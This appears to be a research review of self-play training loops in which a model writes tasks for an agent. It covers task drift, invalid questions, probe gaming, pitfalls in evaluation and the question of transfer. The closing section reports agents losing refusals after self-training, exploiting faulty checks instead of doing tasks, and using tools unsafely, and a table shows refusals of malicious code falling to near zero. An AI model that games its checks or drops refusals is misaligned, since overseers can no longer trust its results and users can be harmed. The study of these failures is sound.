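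In *GenEnv* and the search-agent study, both models learn from the same attempts, so scoring for the generator takes almost no extra compute. Freezing the generator saves only the compute used for its own updates, which leaves little for extra sampling. Saving compute is therefore a weaker reason to freeze the generator in these systems than in systems that train the two models in alternation, at least until scoring takes less compute. Predicting difficulty with a classifier, as Wolf and colleagues do, would reduce the compute needed for both trained and frozen generators.

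## How generated tasks become trivial, repetitive or invalid

Most comparisons of trained and frozen generators cover only a few rounds. In longer runs, training can make a generator's tasks trivial, repetitive, invalid or unlike real use. This is called drift, and it happens because no reward fully measures how good a task is. If a flawed task gets the same reward as a good one and is easier to write, training makes it more common.

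The best-measured cases of these failures come from mathematics and programming, where flaws are easier to detect than in tool use. Several involve *R-Zero*, whose agent learns from its own most common answers.

### Different words, same exercise

Like *Agent0*, *R-Zero* groups the questions in a batch by wording and penalizes each one by its group's share of the batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty fell during training while the questions became more repetitive. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the generator can repeat questions from earlier batches. Because the grouping is based on wording, the penalty also treats a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as new when it is rewritten to be about cars and wheels.

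*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the wording problem. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, sorted 200 of *R-Zero*'s fifth-round training questions by the mathematics involved. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample, and the wording measure split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills 30% of a batch, each of its questions should get a penalty of 0.30. Splitting the type evenly into 22 groups cuts that penalty to 0.014.

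*R-Diverse* compares solutions instead of wording. A coding model writes a short Python function that solves each question, using names such as x and y in place of chickens or cars. Another model turns the function into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the solutions are. The program stores the vectors of earlier questions that passed the difficulty filter, and a new question's penalty for resembling them is

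```
0.5 × max(0, closest − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average − 0.25)
```

where "closest" is its similarity to the nearest stored question and "average" is its mean similarity to all of them. With values of 0.9 and 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, which cancels half of the largest possible difficulty reward in this system. The agent also practises on stored questions, which make up 30% of each round's training set, so that it doesn't forget old skills.

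With a 4-billion-parameter agent, *R-Zero*'s mathematics average peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to its starting value of 42.6. *R-Diverse* reached 52.6 in the fifth round. Removing the penalty and practice based on stored questions lowered that score to 49.6, while removing the comparison of solutions lowered it to 50.5. When Li, Huang and colleagues reran both methods, the advantage was much smaller, with best scores of 49.8 for *R-Diverse* and 49.1 for *R-Zero*.

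*R-Diverse* reduced repetition, but its new questions still often repeated earlier ones. Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar stored questions. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in *R-Zero* and fell from 59% to 53% in *R-Diverse*. *R-Diverse* also requires solutions that fit into a short program, which would make it hard to represent a refund decision that depends on a written policy and a customer's replies.

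*R-Quest*, a method from Li, Huang and colleagues, uses a simpler check. A frozen copy of the starting model compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the question loses its difficulty reward if any of the eight is of the same type. If a share p of the batch is of that type, the question passes with probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. Using 16 comparisons made the questions more varied, but the agent did worse at mathematics in every round tested. The stricter check may have removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which an agent needs to progress.

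### Questions with no right answer

A question is invalid if it leaves out a necessary condition, contradicts itself or has more than one reasonable meaning. GPT-5.6-Sol classified 76.5% of *R-Zero*'s questions as valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth.

The difficulty filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the agent's answers agree, and only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed were valid. These figures imply that a valid question was about 0.6 times as likely to pass as an invalid one, probably because broken questions tend to split the agent's answers. Such splits can also lead to high rewards for broken questions when the reward peaks at half agreement, as in *Agent0*.

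Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm the agent by training two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on matched sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, while in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 in mathematics. The model trained on the set with invalid questions averaged 46.54, barely above the untrained model's 46.17.

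This is the most direct evidence that invalid questions matter. However, the repaired set also contained 507 more usable questions, which a much stronger model helped write. Training a third copy on only the 766 valid questions would show how much of the gap came from the broken questions and how much from the extra practice.

*R-Quest* first teaches the agent to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The agent is penalised for rejecting valid questions. During joint training, the agent checks each generated question nine times. If more than half of the replies are "INVALID", the generator gets a negative reward and the question is not used for training. Otherwise, the generator's reward depends on the question's difficulty and novelty.

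| After ten rounds | *R-Zero* | *R-Quest* |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average (untrained model: 46.17) | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions, before filtering | 49.0% | 94.5–97.5% (rounds 4 to 10) |
| Correct majority answers on valid questions | 2.06% | 54.69% |

The last row shows how the two models can make each other worse. By the tenth round, *R-Zero*'s majority vote was almost always wrong even on valid questions, so nearly every training label was false. Removing the validity check from *R-Quest* caused a late collapse, while removing the novelty check caused only a mild decline.

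The agent is still a poor judge of validity. In the tenth round, it rejected 86.4% of invalid held-out questions, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions) was only 72.9%, so it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. A vote among nine replies may be more accurate, but if the rejected questions are mostly hard ones, the check will limit the agent's improvement. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples that taught the agent to recognize flaws and also judged the final questions, so the validity rates partly measure agreement with that model.

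A Python interpreter or a database can catch some flaws that a model misses, as in the gate experiments. But a valid tool-use task can still go wrong later if a simulated tool returns a made-up result.

### Gaming a cheap estimate of difficulty

PROPEL, a method from Wolf and colleagues, replaces the agent's attempts with a classifier called a probe. For Python puzzles, the probe takes as input the activations at one layer of a frozen copy of the generator, averaged over the last 50 tokens of each task.

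The generator's reward is the probe's score for each valid task and a fixed penalty for each invalid one. Because the probe reads a frozen copy, the generator can raise the score only by writing different tasks, not by changing its own activations.

The probe for the 3-billion-parameter agent had a balanced accuracy of only 65%, but that was enough to double the share of tasks in the target band. A probe saves the most time when each attempt is slow. In a test with a 27-billion-parameter model that planted bugs in software, a single repair attempt could take tens of minutes. On unfamiliar software, the share of bugs that some but not all attempts repaired rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. The share that no attempt repaired also rose, from 18.0% to 60.8%, so the generator often made bugs too hard.

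In the Python experiments, the probe gave high scores to tasks that involved sorting, and these grew to about 74% of the generator's output. Wolf and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train two probes and reward the generator with the lower score. The second was to train an auxiliary probe on the first probe's mistakes and on other tasks from the overused family. The mistakes were valid tasks that the first probe rated as useful but that the agent solved too often or not at all. In the table, a task is useful if the agent solved it one to three times out of eight.

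| Generator's reward | Valid | Useful | In the most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 66.5% | 10.1% | 31.8% |
| Original probe | 90.9% | 20.0% | 73.5% |
| Lower score from two probes | 83.5% | 17.3% | 68.5% |
| Auxiliary probe alone | 99.7% | 1.8% | over 99% |
| Lower score from original and auxiliary probes | 84.0% | 15.3% | 32.1% |

With the auxiliary probe alone, the generator stopped writing sorting tasks and instead wrote very easy text-manipulation tasks. The agent solved 88.6% of them on all eight attempts. This generator had the highest validity in the table, so monitoring validity alone would not have revealed the problem.

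The last row gives a better balance than the second. If useful tasks are spread evenly across topics, those outside the main topic make up 5.3% of the generator's output with the original probe, less than the untrained generator's 6.9%. With both probes, that share is 10.4%. Each version was tested in only one run. Nobody trained an agent on the tasks, so it is unknown how much the narrower range would harm an agent's training.

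### Complexity that teaches nothing

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran their self-play loop for about 200 rounds, far longer than most such loops run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each unproved theorem, the generator writes an easier, related one. The generator's difficulty reward is 1 minus the success rate on the new theorem, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the success rate is among the highest 30% in the batch.

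With this reward alone, the generator learned to write theorems whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives, such as "A or B or C". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the originals. Long lists probably made the theorems harder because the agent had to work out which alternative it could prove, but this did little to help it prove the original theorems.

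Bailey and colleagues therefore add a third model, the Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model with some extra training to give readable ratings. It rates each new theorem on how relevant it is to the unproved one and how cleanly it is written. The generator's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this rating, so a convoluted theorem gets a low reward even at the ideal difficulty. With the Guide, the generated theorems stayed about as long and as simple in form as the originals.

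The Guide helped the agent modestly. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the learning curves that the agent would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 percentage points. The version without the Guide supplied far more provable theorems to train on, so ranking the generators by their number of usable tasks would have put the worse one first.

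Showing the generator the unproved theorems seems to have mattered more than the ratings. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems.

A frozen generator was also tested for long enough to see whether it ran out of useful tasks. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than a trained generator, even one trained without the Guide, because the supply of theorems at the right difficulty shrank as the agent improved. This is better evidence for training the generator than the short tool-calling comparisons, although it comes from theorem proving.

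The Guide needs a list of target problems and someone to define what makes a generated problem good. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions by watching a long trial run and listing each flaw they noticed. A customer-service generator would need a different list of flaws, because it could add needless complexity to the company's policy or the customer's story as well as to the request. The frozen Guide may also fail to recognize useful steps towards problems far beyond the starting model's ability.

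### Requests that few users would make

A task can be valid, new and well matched to the agent but unlike anything a user would ask. Few rewards discourage this, and some encourage it. *Tool-R0*, for example, gives the generator extra reward for stating the tools' argument values in the request. A real user planning the Paris trip might give only the city and the month, and the agent would have to ask for the rest.

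Few studies compare generated tool-use tasks with requests from real users, and the closest evidence is indirect. *ToolSense* (2026) finds that requests in ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, are wordy and tend to paraphrase the tools' documentation. It contrasts them with short requests such as "Show me pre-game odds for today's matches", but a model wrote those too. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its questions are more realistic than those from an earlier method, but another language model judged the realism.

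Studies of document search have used real questions. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), queries from real users of a working search system averaged seven words, while generated queries averaged 10 to 20. Judging by the generated queries, more than 90% of searches needed help from a language model, but only 27.8% of the real ones did. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), nearly half of the questions people submitted in a survey needed live information or a refusal. Generated questions rarely need either, because the generator starts from a document that contains the answer. An agent trained only on such tasks would get little practice at recognizing when it can't help.

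Simulated users have a similar weakness. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users in coding and writing. The simulators missed some common behaviours and produced others that the real users did not show.

One remedy is to show the generator examples of real requests. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that giving a generator example instructions brought its output closer to the examples and usually made it more varied. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. The best score was 12.0 without examples and 29.1 with an example dataset. The experiment used general instructions, not tool-use tasks. The generator can also still drift away from its examples once training rewards something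 else.

### When the loop has nothing new to teach

Even realistic tasks stop helping once the agent has learned what they contain. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that this is why many self-play loops stall. If a model writes the tasks, answers and feedback without outside help, it adds no facts beyond those already in its weights. It can still improve by turning knowledge it has trouble using into patterns it can apply, but only while such patterns remain to be learned.

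They measure these patterns with a quantity called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner of limited size and computing power can extract from data. To estimate it, they train a model on the tasks and compare how well it predicted each token on first sight with how well it predicts it after training:

```
sum over tokens of [ log 1/P(before) − log 1/P(after) ]
```

Suppose training raises the probability the model gives a token from 1/8 to 1/2. The token's loss falls from 3 bits to 1, so it contributes 2 bits. A random digit has a probability of 1/10 both before and after training, so it contributes nothing. A phrase the model had already memorized also contributes nothing. The measure therefore gives low scores both to noise and to tasks the model has mastered.

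In a small experiment based on *Absolute Zero*, the learnable information in the tasks fluctuated over the rounds instead of growing. Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend improving the generator and checker as the agent improves, giving the agent more capacity over time, and having the loop search for outside information, but the experiment doesn't test these proposals. They also note that some learnable patterns have nothing to do with solving tasks, and that few researchers have tested the measure of learnable information.

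Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then use it to score the next round:

```
gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round
```

Wang, Li and colleagues ran *R-Zero* for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain reached zero in the third round, accuracy peaked in the fourth, and the decline began in the ninth. Four common signals gave no clear warning: the variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's output and two measures of how varied the wording was. They propose stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row, which would have ended this run near its peak.

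The gain can't distinguish useful novelty from nonsense, since the small model predicts both poorly. A low gain is a reason to inspect the tasks, but it doesn't identify the fault, because two different problems can produce the same gain. If the small model fits the previous round exactly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the rounds plus the change in entropy (the spread of the data). Suppose the previous round was spread evenly over four types of task. The gain is then zero whether the new round has the same spread or contains only one of the four types.

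### One model falls behind the other

When training alternates between two models, each learns to work with a version of the other that soon changes. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the resulting damage, though its second model writes a harness instead of tasks. The harness is a program that surrounds the agent, tracks its progress and guides it during the task.

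One study trained two models of about 9 billion parameters in long, alternating phases on ALFWorld's household tasks. The success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. To find the cause of the decline, the study tested two successive versions of the agent, each with the same earlier harness and without a harness.

| Agent | No harness | Old harness | Effect of the harness |
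|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |

With the old harness, the later agent did 47.5 points worse than the earlier one. Without a harness, it did 34.5 points worse, and the other 13.0 points came from a worse fit between the agent and the harness. In one task, which was to clean a sponge and put it on a cart, the harness failed to record that the sponge was clean and kept sending the agent back to clean it. The later agent ran out of turns, though it finished in 14 turns without the harness. The earlier agent succeeded both with and without the harness.

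Updating both models from the same attempts alone reached 88.5%, slightly below the 90.5% achieved with a frozen harness writer. The full method reached 97.0%. It also gives the agent extra updates, gives each model's value estimator information about the other model's state, and reweights attempts by how much the other model has changed since they were made.

The lesson may apply less strongly to task generators, because an outdated generator mostly supplies tasks at the wrong difficulty, whereas a bad harness interferes with every step the agent takes. In *Skill Self-Play*, training the generator against an outdated agent removed most of the benefit but caused no collapse. Wu and colleagues also didn't vary phase length on its own, so their results don't show how short a phase needs to be.

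The agent can also leave the generator without a useful training signal. When Bailey and colleagues trained their prover with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, it soon gave nearly the same output on every attempt. Most generated theorems then had a success rate of 0% or 100%, for which the generator received no reward, so it stopped learning and the loop did no better than CISPO alone. They avoided this by training the prover only on correct proofs of theorems that it solved at most half of the time.

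### Warning signs during training

No one has established reliable thresholds for these signs, and most of the cases below come from one or a few runs. Several of the checks need a person or a stronger model to inspect a sample of tasks, because the training loop's own scores can improve while the tasks get worse.

| What to monitor | Warning sign | Measured case |
|---|---|---|
| Types of task, grouped by how to solve them | A few types take over | Five types grew from 17% to 69% of *R-Zero*'s training questions |
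| Similarity to tasks from earlier rounds | More duplicates, even as the wording penalty falls | Duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in *R-Zero* |
| Validity before and after the difficulty filter | A falling rate, or a lower rate after filtering | 39.5% before and 27.6% after in *R-Zero*'s fifth round |
| Real attempts on a sample of tasks that a probe scores | High scores for tasks the agent always or never solves | 99.7% valid but 1.8% useful with the auxiliary probe |
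| Length and form of tasks, compared with target problems or real requests | Growing complexity without progress on the targets | Conclusions nearly ten times as long without the Guide |
| Loss of a small model trained on the previous round | The new round is no harder to predict than the old one | Gain at zero one round before accuracy peaked |
| Spread of success rates on new tasks | Most are 0% or 100% | The generator stopped learning when Bailey and colleagues used CISPO |
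| Current agent with an old partner and with none | The partner becomes a hindrance, or the agent gets worse alone | The harness's effect went from −4 to −17 points |

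## Do gains carry over to real tasks?

Even if a training loop shows none of these warning signs, the agent may have improved only at the kind of task its generator writes and be no more useful to real users. To find out, researchers have to test the agent on tasks from other sources. Results on such tests are mostly positive, but many of the tests check single steps or single tool calls rather than whole tasks.

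### Why the training score can't show progress

Suppose that an agent's success depends only on its skill and the difficulty of the task, both measured on the same scale:

```
success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − skill))
```

If the agent's skill and the tasks' difficulty both rise by 2 units, a success rate of 50% stays at 50%. It also stays there if neither changes, or if the agent gets worse and the generator writes easier tasks to compensate. The agent's training score therefore doesn't measure its progress when the generator keeps difficulty matched to the agent's skill.

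In *GenEnv*, the agent's success rate rose from 13.8% to about 50%, an increase of 1.83 in log-odds. This could happen if the agent improved while task difficulty stayed constant, or if the tasks became easier while the agent learned nothing. The agent's learning probably caused most of the rise, because few batches qualified to update the generator early in training.

### What GenEnv's test scores measure

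Guo and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter agent on five public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 14.2 | 54.5 | Each step separately |
| BFCL (tool calls, long-context part) | 7.0 | 41.8 | Each turn separately |
| API-Bank (tool calls in conversation) | 61.6 | 79.1 | Protocol from an earlier method, ToRL |
| Bamboogle (questions combining facts) | 68.0 | 76.0 | Protocol from ToRL |
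| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 14.3 | 16.6 | Average of four scores for meeting constraints |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 | |

ALFWorld and BFCL account for 73% of the total gain, and on both, an early mistake can't spoil a later step or turn. The agent's ALFWorld score of 54.5 is the percentage of steps it got right, not the percentage of tasks it finished. If every step had an independent 54.5% chance of success and any mistake made the task fail, the agent would finish only about 5% of five-step tasks. The true figure is probably higher, because an agent can often recover from a wrong move. Still, the score isn't comparable with the 66% to 71% success rates of an 8-billion-parameter agent on whole ALFWorld tasks in the *DreamGym* experiments.

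The agent gained only 2.3 points on TravelPlanner, which requires it to produce a complete plan. TravelPlanner may simply be harder than the other four benchmarks, but it is also the closest to the work a travel customer would want done.

The trained agent had a higher average than Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than 50 times its size and averaged 47.9. But the larger model scored only 5.5 on BFCL, less than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The low score probably reflects the expected answer format more than reasoning ability, and training on similar tasks would teach an agent that format.

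### Whether GenEnv had a head start

The three specialized 7-billion-parameter models in the comparison averaged between 22.3 and 34.7. ReSearch and SearchR1 were built for search, and ToRL learned to solve mathematics problems with code. Guo and colleagues write that all methods used "the same base dataset", but they don't name the source of its 544 samples.

The description of the samples suggests that they came from the benchmarks' own domains. A generated task includes the correct action "when the benchmark provides it", and a rollout enters the agent's training data only if it is in a form the benchmark can evaluate. The specialized models probably didn't train on these samples. On BFCL, ToRL scored 0.0 and the other two scored 5.0, all below the untrained model's 7.0, which would be surprising if they had trained on similar tasks.

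The natural baseline for *GenEnv* is therefore the same starting model trained with GRPO on the 544 samples alone, but the main results don't include it. The ablations suggest it would have done well, since an agent trained on fixed variations written by Gemini came within two points of *GenEnv* on the BFCL validation set. Most of the gain on BFCL may come from practice in that benchmark's domain. Such a gain is still useful to a developer who has a few hundred tasks from the agent's intended domain, but it isn't evidence that the agent's skills transfer to new domains.

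### Tool calls that nobody runs

*Tool-R0* is a better test of transfer, because its generator starts without any example tasks. Acikgoz and colleagues report these averages over five tool-calling benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 15.47 | 30.57 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.85 | 47.84 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 43.97 | 48.50 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 36.12 | 40.47 |

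The scoring program breaks each call into its tool name, arguments and values and compares these with a reference, but it never runs the call. An agent can therefore get full marks for a flight booking without having to handle a reply that the flight has sold out.

The two larger Qwen models finished within a point of each other, although the 3-billion-parameter model had started 19 points ahead. The loop seems to have narrowed the gap by teaching the smaller model how to form a call, which the larger one could mostly do already. Structural errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or leaving out an argument, fell by nearly half after training, and unreadable output almost disappeared. Wrong argument values also became less common but remained the main cause of failure.

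Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. The best of these agents, trained on the ToolRL dataset, averaged 46.06, which is 1.8 points below *Tool-R0*. The researchers conclude that a model can write a better curriculum for itself than human experts can. But *Tool-R0* came first on only one of the five benchmarks, Seal-Tools, where it led by 10 points. On the other four, it averaged 38.4, compared with 39.4 for the agent trained on ToolRL and 39.1 for the one trained on ToolACE. A safer conclusion is that self-written tasks did about as well as existing data at this scale, which is still impressive for a method that needs no data.

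Acikgoz and colleagues also combined the two sources of tasks. The model did better when fine-tuned on ToolACE after three rounds of *Tool-R0* than when trained on either alone.

### Agent0 and the price of a Python interpreter

Xia and colleagues report that *Agent0* raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 49.2 to 58.2, but only the trained model had a Python interpreter. The untrained model scores 53.2 when given the interpreter, so training accounts for 5.0 of the 9.0 points gained. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training accounts for 8.3 of the 9.9 points.

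Some evidence suggests that the gains transfer beyond mathematics. On three tests of general reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 31.2 with the interpreter before training and 36.7 after it, although the generator's prompt asked only for competition mathematics. But all ten of *Agent0*'s benchmarks consist of questions with a final answer, so they don't measure whether the agent would be any better at tasks such as changing a customer's booking.

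### Harder tasks or worse answers

*Agent0*'s first-round agent passed 64.0%, 58.5% and 51.0% of the tasks in successive sets. Worse reference answers alone could produce almost the same numbers, even if the tasks got no harder. Suppose that an agent gives the correct answer in 70% of its attempts on every set of tasks. When the reference answer is wrong, 10% of its attempts happen to repeat the same mistake. If c is the share of tasks with correct reference answers, the measured pass rate is

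```
0.70 × c + 0.10 × (1 − c)
```

| Task set | Correct reference answers | Agent's true success rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 90% | 70% | 64% |
| Round 2 | 80% | 70% | 58% |
| Round 3 | 70% | 70% | 52% |

Xia and colleagues don't state which reference answers they used to calculate the pass rates. If they used the majority-vote labels stored with the tasks, the three pass rates measure different things. According to the published algorithm, the first-round agent trained on the first set, so its score there is partly a test of memory. The labels for the second set came from that agent's own votes, so its score there measures how consistent its answers are. The filter also kept only tasks with moderate agreement among those votes, so that score would be moderate whatever the tasks were like. The labels for the third set came from the second-round agent. The pass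 rate could therefore fall across the three sets even if task difficulty and label quality stayed the same.

The remedy is to measure difficulty and label accuracy separately. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) does this for EasyRL, a method that trains a model on its own labels for existing mathematics problems. For each round, the paper reports the share of correct labels and the average difficulty of the selected problems. Both rose over three rounds, which is much better evidence of progress than a falling pass rate. Generated tasks don't come with trusted answers, so a person or a much stronger model has to solve a sample of them to check the labels.

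### Crossing old and new agents with old and new tasks

A developer can learn a lot more by saving the agent and tasks from each round, then testing each saved agent on every saved set of tasks. Here are three invented outcomes, all with a success rate of 50% at the start and end of training.

| What happened | Old agent, old tasks | Old agent, new tasks | New agent, old tasks | New agent, new tasks |
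|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent improved and tasks got harder | 50% | 30% | 75% | 50% |
| Nothing changed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent learned new tasks and forgot old ones | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |

The training score includes only the first and last columns, which are the same in every row. The middle columns distinguish the outcomes, but only if the reference answers are right. If those answers contain the generator's mistakes, an agent that has learned to repeat them could produce the first row's numbers without any real improvement.

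*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) shows how to run part of such a test. Its method starts with tasks in which an agent operates an Ubuntu desktop, then rewrites them over three rounds to probe a particular agent's weaknesses. The plan is to test each of three agents on 100 original tasks and 100 from each round of rewriting, for 1,200 attempts in all. The software that runs and scores the attempts stays fixed while the tasks change, and an audit removes invalid tasks from the results. The agents aren't being trained, so changes in the agents can't explain a falling score. To test a co-evolution loop, a developer would also run the agents saved from each round.

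Zong and colleagues recommend similar tests with past partners, as well as ablations and evaluators not used in training. An outside evaluator matters because an agent can learn to satisfy a particular judge. *EnvHarness* (2026) criticizes *GenEnv* for letting a language model generate both the environment's responses and its success signals, and instead keeps the original environment and its human-written checkers unchanged. The criticism applies to *GenEnv*'s scores during training, which depend on reference answers that come with the generated tasks. It does not apply to the final scores, which come from public benchmarks, or to the environment's responses, since *GenEnv*'s generator writes whole tasks rather than responses to each action.

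### Keeping the test out of the loop

Independent test tasks lose much of their value if they also guide training. *EvoMCP* (2026) trains an agent for three rounds and tests it on long sequences of tool calls across several services, which resemble real work far more than single calls do. However, the agent's attempts at these benchmark tasks also determine what it practises next, and the same tasks then measure its improvement. A higher score could mean that the agent is better at using tools in general or that its training targeted the weaknesses those particular tasks exposed.

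Other recent work separates the two uses:

- *CoEvoBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can improve other agents, divides its tasks into three sets. The model doing the improving sees individual scores on 40 tasks and only overall results on another 200. It sees nothing from the final 253.
- *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) trains agents together with the software around them for ten rounds. It selects versions on a validation set and uses the test set only to report results.
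- *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) evolves a generator of simulated customers using only the official training tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It then tests agents with ten different customers on each official test task, so an agent can't do well just by learning to handle one customer's habits.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set score inflates the reported result, even if no test task influences training. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% at every checkpoint, and a developer tests ten checkpoints on 100 tasks each. If the errors are independent, the best checkpoint will score about 58% on average. Errors on a shared set of tasks are usually correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. *SENTINEL* and the terminal-agent study by Fan and colleagues both report the checkpoint that scored best on the test set.

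Setting the stopping point in advance avoids the problem. *SimWorld Studio* (2026), which generates 3D worlds for navigation, trains an agent for 25 epochs of 20 episodes each. It compares training on tasks of fixed difficulty with training on tasks that get harder as the agent improves, and its final test uses 329 episodes in worlds that other people built. The agent learns by adding rules to its prompt rather than changing its weights, but the same test would work for either method.

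Detecting small differences also requires repeated training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, as they did for *INFUSER* in mathematics and physics, a 2-point gap between two methods reaches two standard errors only with about 16 runs of each. A 5-point gap needs three. *GenEnv*'s 20-point gain is far too large to come from this variation, but most gaps between rival methods are small enough that they could.

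### When the gains stop

Zong and colleagues combine training curves from many papers and find that gains shrink as training goes on. They scale each curve so that the starting score is 0, the best score is 1 and all runs have the same length, and they leave out runs that never improved. The combined curve therefore shows the typical shape of a successful run, but not how often loops fail or how many rounds it usually takes to reach a plateau.

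The choice of starting score can also make gains appear to plateau. *Agent0*'s 8-billion-parameter agent scored 55.1, 56.5 and 58.2 in mathematics after its three rounds. The first round accounts for 66% of the total gain if the starting score is that of the model without Python, but the gains per round are 1.9, 1.4 and 1.7 points, with no sign of slowing, if it is that of the model with Python. The 4-billion-parameter agent did level off, scoring 51.9, 52.2 and 52.5.

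Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that their smaller agents stopped improving after about three rounds because the generator and the agent had reached the limits of the knowledge in their shared starting model. They suggest that a larger model takes longer to reach those limits. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which jointly trains a question writer and a search agent, also found little or no benefit from further rounds after early gains. But in *MM-Zero* (2026), a training loop for models that work with images, the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model was still rising in the fifth round.

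A plateau can also come from a limited supply of new tasks. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to locate things in satellite and aerial images without human labels. With a fixed pool of questions, the model's test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when gains were levelling off. When the pool doubled at each stage, accuracy kept rising. A task generator can in principle keep producing new tasks, but if they become repetitive, the agent is in much the same position as one trained on a fixed pool. When gains level off, it is therefore worth trying more varied tasks before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

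### Use at large laboratories

There is little public information about whether large AI laboratories train task generators jointly with their commercial agents. *Agent0* has an author at Google, but its experiments use small open models and do not show how Google trains its own models.

In most published work with agents of around 30 billion parameters, a stronger model with fixed weights writes the tasks. In *EvoMCP*, Qwen3.8-Max writes the tasks and demonstrates solutions, and a 27-billion-parameter agent learns from 2,400 checked demonstrations per round. *SENTINEL*, *CoEvolve* and the terminal-agent study also keep the task writer's weights fixed. These projects show that adaptive task generation is practical for larger agents, but they don't test whether also training the generator would improve results.

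## Does training on self-written tasks keep an agent safe?

An agent can improve on every capability test and still become more willing to cause harm. In a co-evolution loop, models write thousands of tasks that no person reads, and the rewards measure success and difficulty. According to the summary in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), *Agent0*'s generator reward has no term for acceptable conduct. *SENTINEL* comes closer to addressing conduct because its agent has to follow a company policy, but it covers only the rules in that policy.

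The harm can take several forms:

- **Lost refusals:** the agent carries out a harmful request that it would have refused before training.
- **Exploited checks:** the agent learns to satisfy a faulty check or simulator instead of doing the task, like the hasty agent whose booking tool always confirms.
- **Unsafe tool use:** the request is legitimate, but the agent does damage while completing it, for example by deleting files the user needs.

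In principle, training only on harmless tasks can weaken an agent's tendency to refuse. Suppose the agent completes an ordinary booking in seven of eight attempts and refuses in the eighth. The refusal gets a GRPO advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight. That update is correct for the booking, but a loop without harmful requests never produces an update that reinforces refusal, so the agent may become less likely to refuse in general.

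### Safety before and after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call unintended, harmful changes in self-improving agents "misevolution". They tested four published models trained with *Absolute Zero*, in which one model writes and solves programming tasks. The first three columns of results give the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, and the last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

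| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refusals (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

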